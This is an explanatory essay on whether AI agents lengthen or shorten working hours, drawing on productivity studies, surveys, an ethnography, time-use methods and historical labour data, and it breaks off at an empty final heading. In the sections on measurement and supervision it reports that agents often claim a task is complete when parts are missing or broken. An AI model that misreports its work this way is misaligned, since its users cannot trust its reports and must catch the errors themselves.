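# Whether AI agents that multiply output lengthen working hours or free time

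## The question and how working time is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps, with little human input between them. For example, while a chatbot answers a question about a spreadsheet, an agent can open the spreadsheet, correct the formulas, run a check and deliver the file. People who work with agents can produce far more in an hour than before. It is an open question whether they then work fewer hours, more hours or about the same.

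A related question is whether workers would endorse the outcome. Someone may work until midnight with three agents because every next step is easy and interesting, and later wish they had stopped at six. A person's reflective interests are what they would want for their own life after informed and calm consideration, as opposed to what they choose in the moment. Nobody can say whether agents serve those interests without knowing how agents affect people's time, which is hard to measure.

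### What agents do in a working day

Most of the evidence comes from software development, where agents spread first. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop. A program sends the model the task, and the model replies with either a tool to use (search the code, edit a file, run the tests) or a message that the task is complete. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and queries the model again. The loop runs in the background, and developers attend to the agent between other tasks. Cautious users approve each action, while more trusting users let the agent run and look only at the result.

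The human still does supervision work, which is the time spent instructing an agent, waiting for it, and checking and correcting its output. How this breaks up a day depends on how long the agent runs. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers said they mostly gave agents small, well-defined tasks when working on a company's live software, and agents finished these in a minute or less. Prototypes took 20 to 25 minutes, and one very experienced user reported runs of 15 to 20 minutes. A one-minute run allows only a short pause at the desk, but a twenty-minute run is long enough to start a second agent or go for a walk, and much of the dispute about working hours is about which of the two people do.

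Use of AI agents has grown fast. Robbes and colleagues estimated that by February 2026 between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code, had adopted coding agents. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work, had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development. Codex and ChatGPT Work, a newer agent for general office tasks, together passed 10 million users in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and 35 million by the end of September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). All these user counts come from OpenAI.

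OpenAI's usage data also give the most detailed picture of how people work with an agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people on personal accounts, people on company accounts and OpenAI's own staff. Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. In the week before June 11, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at the same time, compared with 10.7% of users at OpenAI. Of the OpenAI users, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

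The tasks also got bigger. An automated classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled personal-account users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. One such request in a month is enough to count, so people who send more requests are more likely to be included, and the figure does not mean that a quarter of users regularly hand over whole days of work.

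Nor do the data on volume translate into human time. Output tokens, the units of text that a model generates, rose at least tenfold between November 2025 and June 2026 for the median worker in every job function at OpenAI. Tokens are a measure of engagement, which means how much people use a product, counted in time, sessions, messages or tokens. Running time is no better as a guide. The median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on June 11, while those at the 99th percentile ran up about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only because overlapping runs add up. (All six researchers work for OpenAI or under contract to it, and they themselves warn that its staff, who have unlimited use and plenty of encouragement, are not typical.)

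### How much of the extra output arrives

Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, says its engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the figure and called the real productivity gain unclear. That doubt is fair because code is an intermediate product. A developer writes code, groups related changes into a "commit", submits the commits as a "pull request" for colleagues to review, and eventually packages the whole project as a release that others can install.

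Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at each of these stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Comparing users with non-users would introduce selection bias, because differences that existed before the tool can be mistaken for its effect. Developers also tend to adopt a new tool when they are busy. The economists therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier, before agents had spread, and compared how much each changed from their own previous level. This is a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change among people affected by something with the change among people who were not.

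For agents that work alongside the developer in real time, researchers found 741% more lines of code five to seven months after adoption. The gain shrinks at almost every step after that: 187% more files touched, 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests, 26% more projects worked on, and 20% more releases. Adding the effects of older autocomplete tools and of agents that work on their own brings the total increase to 180% for commits and about 30% for releases. App marketplaces show a similar pattern. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months did not rise.

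Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human effort needed to review the code, fit it together and decide what to release, for which more code is a poor substitute. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25, where 1 is the neutral case and 0 means fixed proportions. With their fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

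That proviso matters a great deal for working hours. The model holds human effort fixed, an acknowledged simplification that keeps the mathematics tractable. A real developer with a backlog of unreviewed pull requests can leave it until Monday or stay late to clear it. The outcomes are also commits and releases per week, not per hour, so a developer who worked longer hours after adopting an agent would appear more productive in these data.

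The output estimates look fairly solid. Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two tools without AI and found a lasting gain of 23% in commits for one and none for the other, so busy spells cannot explain an effect of 109%. The size of the effect in any given workplace is less certain. Commits rose 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active, who are presumably closer to full-time professionals, and the data cover only public projects, not companies' private software. The developers studied had all started using agents by the end of 2025. The effect of Claude Code jumped when a stronger model arrived in November of that year, so the agents of late 2026 may well raise output more.

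### Hours, span, intensity and after-hours work

People who say that agents make them "work more" can mean four different things.

- **Working hours** are the time a person spends working, whether or not anyone pays for it or records it.
- **Workday span** is the time from the first to the last recorded work activity of a day, breaks included.
- **Work intensity** is the effort demanded in each hour of work: pace, number of parallel tasks, lack of pauses.
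- **After-hours work** is work done outside a person's normal schedule, such as evenings and weekends.

Someone who works from nine to five with an hour for lunch has seven working hours and a span of eight. If they open the laptop for ten minutes at ten one night to see whether an agent has finished, their working hours rise by about 2%, while their span rises by 65%, to thirteen hours and ten minutes. If they instead move three hours of work from the afternoon to the evening, after-hours work rises by three hours and total hours stay the same. If they keep to nine-to-five but run four agents where they used to run one, only the intensity of their work changes, and measures of time don't capture that.

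Developers' own accounts are most mixed on the intensity of work. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said that agents reduced their workload and 72% that agents reduced the mental effort of their tasks. The same developers described supervision as demanding, especially understanding and checking code they had not written, and 41% said agents often reported a task complete when parts were missing or broken. Among technical users in another survey, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 31% reported a higher cognitive load because of agents and 51% a lower one. The word "workload" is ambiguous in a questionnaire because a person who reports less of it may have shorter hours or less demanding work.

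### Diaries, payroll records, surveys and activity logs

In a time diary, a person lists everything they did over a day, in order, with start and end times. The American Time Use Survey, for instance, covers one day per person, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. the next day. Because the entries must add up to 24 hours, anyone who exaggerates their working hours has to record less time for sleep, meals or something else. Diaries also count unpaid work in the same way as paid work. They are probably the best way to measure total hours. But a single day reveals little about one person's week, and diaries miss short episodes, so two minutes spent checking an agent during dinner are recorded as dinner.

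Payroll records show the hours an employer pays for. They are precise and span years for hourly staff, but for a salaried programmer or lawyer they usually show the hours in the contract, however long the person actually works. Many heavy users of agents are on salaries, so payroll data could stay flat even if agents made their working days much shorter or longer.

Surveys are cheap, and researchers can ask about hours and AI use in the same questionnaire. But people round their hours to 40 or 50, and those who report very long weeks tend to report more than their diaries would show. Questions about hours *saved* have worse problems. The one in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* covered only the time a respondent's own tool saved or added. It left out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material, although 55% of those who answered a separate question reported handling material they suspected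 of being AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week.

A reported time saving also depends on what the worker would have done without the agent. Respondents to that survey gave 44 substantive descriptions of work they had done in the past month only because the agent existed, and only one respondent wrote that the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. This is task expansion, which means taking on work that one would earlier have left undone, postponed or given to someone else. Suppose a developer spends two hours with an agent on a small tool that would have taken two days by hand. They may report in good faith that they saved fourteen hours, but if they would never have built the tool otherwise, their week got two hours longer.

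An activity log is a timestamped record that software keeps of what a worker did, such as reading emails or submitting code. Logs cover thousands of people every day and do not depend on memory, so they are good at showing when people work. They leave out in-person meetings, phone calls and thinking, so a forty-minute gap could mean that the worker was taking a walk or thinking about a hard problem.

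*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) points out that every additional commit, pull request or review leaves a timestamp. By adding timestamps, agents can make the working day look longer in the logs even if its length has not changed. Suppose a developer works nine hours a day and leaves timestamps at random moments. The expected time between the first and last timestamps is 4.5 hours with three a day and 7.6 hours with twelve. Agents can also submit code themselves, sometimes under the developer's name, so a commit at three in the morning does not prove that anyone was working.

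Product statistics need similar care. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This average doesn't show whether those hours replace time they used to spend typing code by hand or add to their total working time.

### The hours identity and time rebound

A simple piece of accounting keeps these things in order:

$$\text{hours} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{human time per task}$$

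Working time equals the number of tasks multiplied by the average human time per task. This is true by definition, whatever counts as a task, as long as human time includes supervising the agent and excludes time the agent runs while its user does something else. Suppose a person does eight tasks a day at 60 minutes each, and an agent cuts the human time to 15 minutes per task. The same eight tasks now take two hours instead of eight. How much of the six hours saved becomes free time depends on how many more tasks the person takes on.

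| Tasks per day | Working hours | Time rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0% |
| 16 | 4 | 33% |
| 32 | 8 | 100% |
| 40 | 10 | 133% |

Hours fall if the number of tasks less than quadruples and rise if it more than quadruples. Time rebound is the part of a time saving that is used up because people do more of what has become quicker. With $N_0$ and $N_1$ for the number of tasks before and after, and $t_0$ and $t_1$ for the human time per task,

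$$\text{time rebound} = \frac{(N_1 - N_0)\,t_1}{N_0\,(t_0 - t_1)}.$$

If a worker does sixteen tasks instead of eight, the extra eight take two hours, or 33% of the six hours the tool saves. When extra tasks take more than 100% of the time saved, the working day gets longer even though the tool saves time on every task.

Under this identity, output data alone cannot determine whether hours rose or fell. Demirer and colleagues found commits at about 2.8 times their earlier level across all tools. Hours spent on commits fell only if human time per commit dropped below 36% of its earlier level. Releases were at 1.3 times their earlier level, so hours spent on them fell only if human time per release dropped below 77% of its earlier level. Nobody measured human time per commit or per release, so the study is compatible with both shorter and longer hours.

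An agent also affects only part of a job. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites surveys in which active coding takes up about 11% to 16% of a developer's week. At 11% of a 40-hour week, an agent that cuts coding time by three quarters saves 3.3 hours, even with no rebound. The share depends heavily on what counts as coding. Another survey, which included debugging and restructuring old code, put it at more than 60%. At 60%, the same cut would save 18 hours. Current agents do debug and restructure code, so the narrow definition probably understates how much of the job they affect.

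### Income and substitution effects

How many tasks people take on is partly a choice, which economists usually analyze in terms of a substitution effect and an income effect. If an agent doubles the work that a freelancer paid per job finishes in an hour, and prices hold, the freelancer's hourly earnings double. An hour off then costs twice as much in lost earnings, which is a reason to work more (the substitution effect). The freelancer also earns more for any given number of hours, so additional money matters less relative to free time, which is a reason to work less (the income effect).

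To see which effect wins, let the freelancer choose hours $h$ at hourly earnings $w$, spend everything they earn, so that consumption is $c = wh$, and maximise

$$\frac{c^{1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma} \;-\; \psi\,\frac{h^{1+1/\varphi}}{1+1/\varphi}.$$

The left-hand term is the benefit of consumption, which becomes $\ln c$ when $\sigma = 1$. The right-hand term is the burden of work, where $\psi$ measures how unpleasant work is. Consumption curvature, $\sigma$, measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. The labour-supply elasticity, $\varphi$, is the percentage by which hours would rise if pay rose 1% and the value of extra money stayed the same.

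The freelancer keeps working until the last hour brings in just as much as it costs them, that is, until $w\,c^{-\sigma} = \psi\,h^{1/\varphi}$. Putting $wh$ in place of $c$ and solving for hours gives

$$h \;\propto\; w^{\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma + 1/\varphi}}.$$

Whether hours rise or fall depends on whether $\sigma$ is below or above one. Take $\varphi = 0.5$ and double $w$. With $\sigma = 1.5$, hours fall by about 9%, from 40 a week to 36. With $\sigma = 1$, they stay at 40 because the two effects cancel. With $\sigma = 0.5$, they rise by about 15%, to 46. None of the three values is implausible, so theory alone can't settle the direction. The long fall in working hours as earnings grew suggests a $\sigma$ somewhat above one, but that happened over generations and may not describe a freelancer in the first year with a new tool.

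The formula also assumes that workers have no other income, that their hourly earnings rise with output, and that they choose their own hours. Savings or a partner's salary would weaken the income effect, since higher hourly earnings would then raise total income by a smaller proportion. An employee on a fixed salary who doubles their output may see no change in $w$ and may have no control over $h$.

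The calculation holds $\psi$, the burden of work, constant, but agents plausibly change it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 72% of developers said that agents made coding more enjoyable. If work became 20% less of a burden, then with $\sigma = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.5$ the freelancer would choose to work about 8% longer at the same hourly pay. For a developer worn out by checking five agents at once, $\psi$ rises and hours fall.

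## The case that agents lengthen the working day

Those who think agents lengthen the working day doubt that people decide how long to work and then stop, as the formula for the freelancer's hours assumes. Starting a task with an agent can take one sentence, so people start many more tasks, and each leaves something to check, fix or try next. On this view, time rebound can exceed 100% without any manager asking for more work.

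### Eight months inside one company

The fullest evidence for this view comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley's Haas School of Business. They studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The company offered all staff AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it*. An order to use AI therefore can't explain any extra work, though subtler pressure still could.

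Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the business school, that the two researchers had started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. Ye was on site regularly, watched how people arranged their days and moved between tasks, and sat in on meetings. The study also included more than 40 interviews across the company's departments. Ye asked people to describe their workflows, what they now attempted that they would not have before, where their time went and how they felt at the end of the day.

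The researchers found three patterns. First, people took on work that would earlier have belonged to someone else, or that nobody would have tried. Second, work spread into pauses, with people sending prompts at lunch, before meetings, or in the evening when they had an idea. LeadDev's *‘Addictive’ agentic coding has developers losing sleep* (2026) reports that the researchers often saw workers send a prompt just before leaving their desk so that the agent could work while they were away. Third, people worked on many tasks at once. They wrote code by hand while the AI produced an alternative version, ran several agents in parallel, or revived long-deferred tasks because an agent could take them on in the background.

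Each pattern leads to the next. Someone who takes on a prototype on top of their usual tasks has more open work than fits between nine and five. Starting a piece of it takes thirty seconds, so they do it just before a meeting. The agent runs during the meeting, and afterwards they have two or three results to review alongside their other work. Each result gives them something else to try, which is task expansion again. Ye also describes a slower loop, in which people who can do more deliver more, the extra effort becomes the standard, and they feel pushed to take on still more. This loop probably matters more for working hours, since it could continue after the fun had worn off.

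People described momentum and a sense of being able to do more when they talked about the moments of prompting and experimenting. But when they considered their work over a longer period, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect.

Ranganathan and Ye wrote that employees "extended work into more hours of the day". This finding mainly concerns the span of the workday and after-hours work. If a prompt takes half a minute, someone could send ten outside normal hours and lose most of their breaks, but add only five minutes to their working hours. Observation and interviews can show that work spread into the evening and why, but they measure total time poorly. The study is strong evidence that work became more intense and more spread out at this company, but weaker evidence that total hours rose, and it gives no figure for how much.

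### Work that would not have existed

A rebound of that size needs many additional tasks, and *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a case study of JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, shows where they come from. Its staff survey collected 44 descriptions of work that agents had made possible. Of these, 36% involved an unfamiliar language, codebase or area, 25% were tasks that people would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else, 23% were prototypes and experiments, and 20% were internal tools (an answer could fall into more than one category). One respondent mentioned a problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up".

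The same survey gives a reason to be careful with reported savings. Technical staff said coding agents saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. Those who had used the agent only for coding reported 3 hours, while those who had also used it for two or more other activities, such as research or planning, reported 10. Agents may save a lot of time in research and planning, or people who took on new kinds of work may have counted hours they would never have spent by hand. Both are probably true to some degree, and the survey results don't show how much each contributes.

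JetBrains also supplied usage records for 404 engineers over five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits, and up to two fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits. This is consistent with much agent use going into exploration that leaves no trace in the code. In 59% of answers about the value of the week's tasks, respondents chose experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. But the records don't show what tokens were used for, so wasted tokens can't be distinguished from those that went into a useful prototype. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their commits would predict, 31% of their agent calls fell in sessions of over two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks. The engineers may have worked for longer stretches, or their agents may have run for longer while they were elsewhere.

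Only some of the new work is valuable. An engineer told Anthropic's researchers that they could now work capably on interfaces and databases, which they had previously been too frightened to touch. But the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Agent Psychosis*, described two months of excessive prompting and very little sleep, during which he built many tools that he then mostly didn't use. Building tools had become so easy that the hard part was using or polishing them.

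Being able to do more can also make people feel that they have to. One participant interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". The same person still checked the output line by line because they were accountable for it.

### Minding the agents

Supervision work determines how much of a day several agents can fill. Suppose each run of an agent needs five minutes of human attention, for instructions and checking, and then takes 20 minutes on its own. With one agent, the user has 20 free minutes in every 25. With five agents, one of them always needs attention and the free minutes are gone. More generally, if a run takes $r$ minutes of agent time and $h$ minutes of human time, one person can keep

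$$1 + \frac{r}{h}$$

agents busy. Better agents run for longer without help, which raises $r$. This could give people longer breaks, but anyone who fills every gap with another agent gets more agents to mind instead. (Real people run out of attention earlier than the formula suggests, because switching between tasks takes time too.)

Many Anthropic employees seem to be past that point. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported from the same study, in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a human. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would take about half the working week. The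 share of interactive sessions spent managing other agents rose from 10% to 22%. Meetings also grew by 20% for the median employee and by 16% for technical staff who manage nobody, and the company's growth explains only part of the increase.

None of these figures measures working hours, and an agent may well be waiting because its user has gone home. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs very little, so the pressure to keep it busy is partly habit. Hochstein places the findings within cognitive systems engineering, a field that developed around the automation of safety-critical systems in the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do and creates some entirely new work, rather than simply leaving them with less to do.

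*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. It asked about ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across several agents, and 63% of respondents rated at least five of them as very or extremely demanding mentally. Most respondents (83%) also said agents had lightened their workload, which seems to contradict the view that agents add work, but half of all respondents reported both a lighter workload and this level of mental demand.

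The two answers are compatible if agents take over the easy work and leave the hard work to people. A developer who used to alternate between difficult design and routine typing now has less to do overall, but the remaining work is reading unfamiliar code and deciding whether to trust it. If so, agents make work more intense, and their effect on hours is still uncertain.

People can also spend less time supervising agents. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 50% said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This shortens their working day, at least until something breaks. Others check the code and lose the time the agent saved. A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) said that reviewing plausible code with subtle errors had taken longer than writing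 the feature from scratch.

The best-known figures for office workers in general come from a survey of 6,000 "digital workers" in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia in December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents said AI saved them roughly 11 hours a week, according to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, but they also spent more than six hours a week on "botsitting", which meant checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. Botsitting took up 37% of their time with AI, and producing work with it took up 36%. If six hours was 37% of that time, they spent about 16 hours a week with AI in total.

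Whether this worker's week gets longer depends on whether the 11 hours saved are counted before or after botsitting. Paul Leonardi, who co-wrote the survey, said that most people don't realise how much time they spend on the tools to get the savings they claim, which suggests that botsitting has yet to be subtracted. The net saving is then about five hours, and a worker who takes on six hours of additional tasks has a longer week than without AI. If the 11 hours are already net, the same worker still works five hours less. In either case the respondents' estimates are rough, and they mostly concern chatbots, which need a new prompt for every step. Glean, a company that sells AI search of internal documents, sponsors the institute behind the survey. Leonardi says that some of the time goes to gathering files and documentation, which is the problem Glean's product is meant to solve.

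### Time that colleagues lose

An agent can save its user an hour but create more than an hour of work for other people. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads and 50% of other staff had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Engineers at the company in the Berkeley study were often asked to coach colleagues from outside the technical teams and review their "vibe-coded" work, meaning software made by describing it to an AI without giving the code much attention. Ronacher, who maintains open-source projects, receives pull requests that "took someone a minute to generate and take an hour to review".

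The same thing happens outside software. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Some interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026): one heavy user sent the IT department seven pages of AI-written instructions, and others had Claude email the entire company. If twenty colleagues each spend ten minutes working out what they need to do about such an email, it takes up more than three hours of their time, though it took the sender only a few seconds.

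This extra work is easy to miss because it falls on someone other than the person who reports the time saved. It also makes individual restraint less likely to keep hours in check, since a reviewer who never opens an agent after five still has a longer queue in the morning.

### One more prompt

Programming by hand has natural stopping points, such as when the programmer's fingers and eyes get tired, a function is finished, or the next step is so laborious that it can wait until tomorrow. With an agent, the next step takes only a sentence to request, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will work. Suppose each prompt takes two minutes and has a one-in-four chance of getting a feature to run. About one time in ten, the first eight prompts all fail. The ninth is still as likely to work as the first, so any reason the programmer had to continue a quarter of an hour earlier still applies. In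 practice, repeated failure is often a sign that the approach is wrong, but an agent that reports success when parts are missing makes this hard to recognize. When the feature does run, the programmer has another one to build.

Many heavy users describe this pull. Steve Yegge, a veteran developer who promotes AI coding, called it "genuinely addictive", compared it to a slot machine and reported suddenly falling asleep after long sessions. Eren Celebi, a principal engineer at the advertising firm WPP, told LeadDev that he codes later into the day without anyone telling him to, "because I can't get myself to get up from the computer". Doug Sims, a senior engineer at Paramount, can keep his day job within normal hours, but says that he had a normal social life until last year and now feels compelled to work on side projects, so that "the weekends just disappear". Willison knows people who lose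 sleep over one more prompt, but some of his own experience suggests shorter days, because his mental energy for the day is almost gone after an hour or two with several projects in parallel.

Some accounts are extreme. Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spends 16 hours a day giving commands to agents and gets nervous when he has not used his full monthly token allowance. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, posted about a 19-hour day that ended at five in the morning. Quentin Rousseau, co-founder of a software company, could not sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed medication. He believes the tools are designed to be addictive, but his experience as a user can't establish what their makers intended.

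Testimony like this is good evidence that the mechanism exists. These people like the tools, many have decades of experience to compare with, and most don't describe anyone forcing them to work longer. But it cannot show how common the experience is. A developer who finished early has no striking story to post, and reporters who look for exhausted developers will find them. Most of the accounts also lack a baseline. Founders and enthusiastic programmers worked through the night long before AI, as Axios points out, and someone who codes until 2 a.m. with an agent might have coded until 1 a.m. without it.

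Two studies also provide evidence against the comparison with addiction. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) surveyed software engineers who use language models. Many reported alarming-sounding signs, such as difficulty cutting down or emotional reactions to losing access. But when they described their everyday work, they seldom mentioned loss of control or serious disruption, and the researchers concluded that heavy use was mostly practical and goal-oriented. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which used EEG recordings of brain activity to study vibe coding, found that people became less interested in the project but did not reduce their effort. The researchers link this to earlier findings that the brain responds less to rewards that do not depend on one's own choices. These findings do not fit well with the picture of coders as constantly excited.

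The case for longer days doesn't depend on addiction, though. Someone who works until nine to finish a sensible, interesting task has worked as late as someone who can't stop. The difference affects whether working late is against their interests, which is a separate question.

### Objections

The Berkeley study is an ethnography of a single company, so it can't show how many other companies are like it. The best reply is that other sources report parts of the same pattern. JetBrains staff describe task expansion, Anthropic's staff manage many threads at once, and most of the 203 developers surveyed across 25 countries find much of the supervision demanding. But JetBrains and Anthropic both build AI tools, so they aren't a random sample either. Anthropic's interviews also cover law firms and old manufacturing companies. According to 虎嗅网, of the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised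 the company's output, 19% cut its costs, 7% benefited employees directly, and only 1% gave anyone more rest. The 1% figure is probably too low, because some employees hid the time they saved from their managers and may have hidden it from interviewers too.

Heavy users are also unusual people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said that AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Defenders of the view can answer that these 9% are the right people to study because agents multiply their output. That is fair for now, but others may not behave the same way when agents reach them. Many programmers enjoy programming and do it in their spare time, but few people would do that with insurance claims,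 and someone whose agent clears the day's claims by two o'clock may not want to look for more.

Novelty may also explain some of these effects. Sims himself expects the ill effects to lessen as the excitement fades, and Ronacher's sleepless period lasted two months. But respondents in the developer survey had used agents for a median of 12 months, and most still found much of the supervision hard. In Ye's account, strain builds up over time as extra effort becomes the normal standard. The novelty may also return with each new model, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's staff start on harder problems as soon as one is available. These replies are better evidence that the work stays intense than that the hours stay long. A developer in their second year with agents could stop earlier because the work is exhausting, as Willison's experience suggests.

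Other causes could produce the same long days. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* (2026) reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time, but these companies are racing each other and might demand such hours with any tools. Activity logs cover more people than interviews do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the daily span of developers' logged activity lengthened by about 40 minutes after they adopted AI, though extra timestamps inflate that figure.

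The hardest objection to answer is that people don't have to fill the time while their agents run with more work. Alon Sabi, a developer and company founder, also sometimes stays up late working on projects, but while his agents work he now goes for walks and thinks about what they should build next. He credits his earlier experience as an engineering manager, which taught him to break up work and delegate most of it, and argues that the human still sets the pace.

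## The case that agents free time

People who expect agents to free time think that most users will end up more like Sabi, who goes for walks while the agents run, than like the founders who code until five in the morning. Their historical evidence is that output per hour has multiplied since the nineteenth century, and people in rich countries now work far fewer hours. They also point out that many jobs contain a limited amount of work. An insurance clerk handles the claims that come in, and few people want to write twice as many emails. If the number of tasks stays the same and each one takes less time, hours fall.

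### Two centuries of shorter weeks

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), written during the Great Depression. Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading economies would rise four- to eightfold within a hundred years. People would then share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mostly because they would be unhappy with no work at all. He thought growth could fairly soon satisfy the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, but conceded that the need to have more than the neighbours might be insatiable.

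The forecast of shorter hours continued an existing trend. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) puts the average full-time week in the United States at 69 hours in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 by 1970. Hours fell in other rich countries too. According to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*, the average worker worked between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and between 1,300 and 1,800 recently. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) explains that the older figures cover full-time production workers outside farming, while the newer ones cover everyone with a job. The comparison therefore somewhat exaggerates the fall, because part-timers lower the recent average.

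Why would people work less when an hour of work earns them more? Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, answer that the income effect slightly outweighs the substitution effect. They find that hours have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across many countries for well over a century. In their model, when output per hour grows by a factor $\gamma$, hours change by the factor

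$$\gamma^{-\nu},$$

where $\nu$ measures how far the income effect wins. If output per hour grows 2% a year and hours fall 0.4%, $\nu$ is about 0.2. In the formula for the freelancer's hours, with a labour-supply elasticity of 0.5, that corresponds to a consumption curvature of 1.75.

With $\nu = 0.2$, doubling output per hour shortens a 40-hour week to about 35 hours. Producing the same output as before would take only 20. People therefore take about a quarter of the saved time as free time and use the rest to produce more, a time rebound of roughly 74%. Historically, tasks expanded enormously, but they did not use up all the time saved.

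With the same value, $\nu = 0.2$, hours fall much less than Keynes predicted. For living standards to rise eightfold while people work less, output per hour has to rise more than thirteenfold, which shortens a 47-hour week to about 28 hours rather than his 15. Boppart and Krusell call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction.

This process was slow, which complicates applying it to agents. At 2% growth a year, output per hour takes 35 years to double, so the working week shortens by five hours over that time, or about nine minutes a year. Boppart and Krusell warn that such a trend can't be seen in data over short periods. If agents squeezed 35 years of growth into five, a jump with no precedent in the long-run record, people might take the same five hours a week as free time, or they might need a generation to get used to being richer.

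### The American exception

The United States appears to be an exception. Hours worked per working-age adult there have not fallen overall since the Second World War, although output per hour kept rising. Boppart and Krusell attribute this to a large rise in the share of people with jobs. They estimate that hours per employed person fell by about 0.2% a year between 1970 and 2015, and a time-use survey also shows a decline.

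Friedman's figures are less encouraging, with the average American worker putting in 38.5 hours a week in both 1980 and 2012. OECD data collected by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) fall between the two accounts. From 1985 to 2016, annual hours per worker dropped by 3% in the United States, 16% in Germany and 18% in Japan. These totals include part-timers, so a country's average can fall without anybody's full-time week getting shorter. The series differ in whom they cover and how they count, but in all of them American hours have fallen slowly at best since about 1980.

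One of several explanations Friedman considers is that work has become more pleasant. In 1870 farmers and farm labourers made up almost half of the American workforce, and today they are about 1%. Office work is less of a burden than ploughing, so people may be willing to do more of it. But the move off the farms was well under way long before the working week stopped shrinking, so it can't explain why the change came in the 1970s.

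The slowdown in pay fits the date better. Median family income grew 2.8% a year after inflation from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3% a year over the next four decades. The average hourly wage of nonsupervisory private-sector workers outside farming was 5% lower in 2013 than in 1973. Output per person kept growing, but inequality widened and most of the gain went to people with above-median incomes. The income effect doesn't apply to workers who aren't getting richer, so they have no particular reason to cut their hours.

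One turning point in one country is weak evidence, and many other things changed in the 1970s. But if Friedman is right, the American exception means that Boppart and Krusell's mechanism still works, but only when workers receive the gains from higher productivity. A freelancer who doubles their output with agents receives those gains as long as prices don't fall. An employee on a fixed salary may be able to gain only the time saved.

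### Two fewer hours of email

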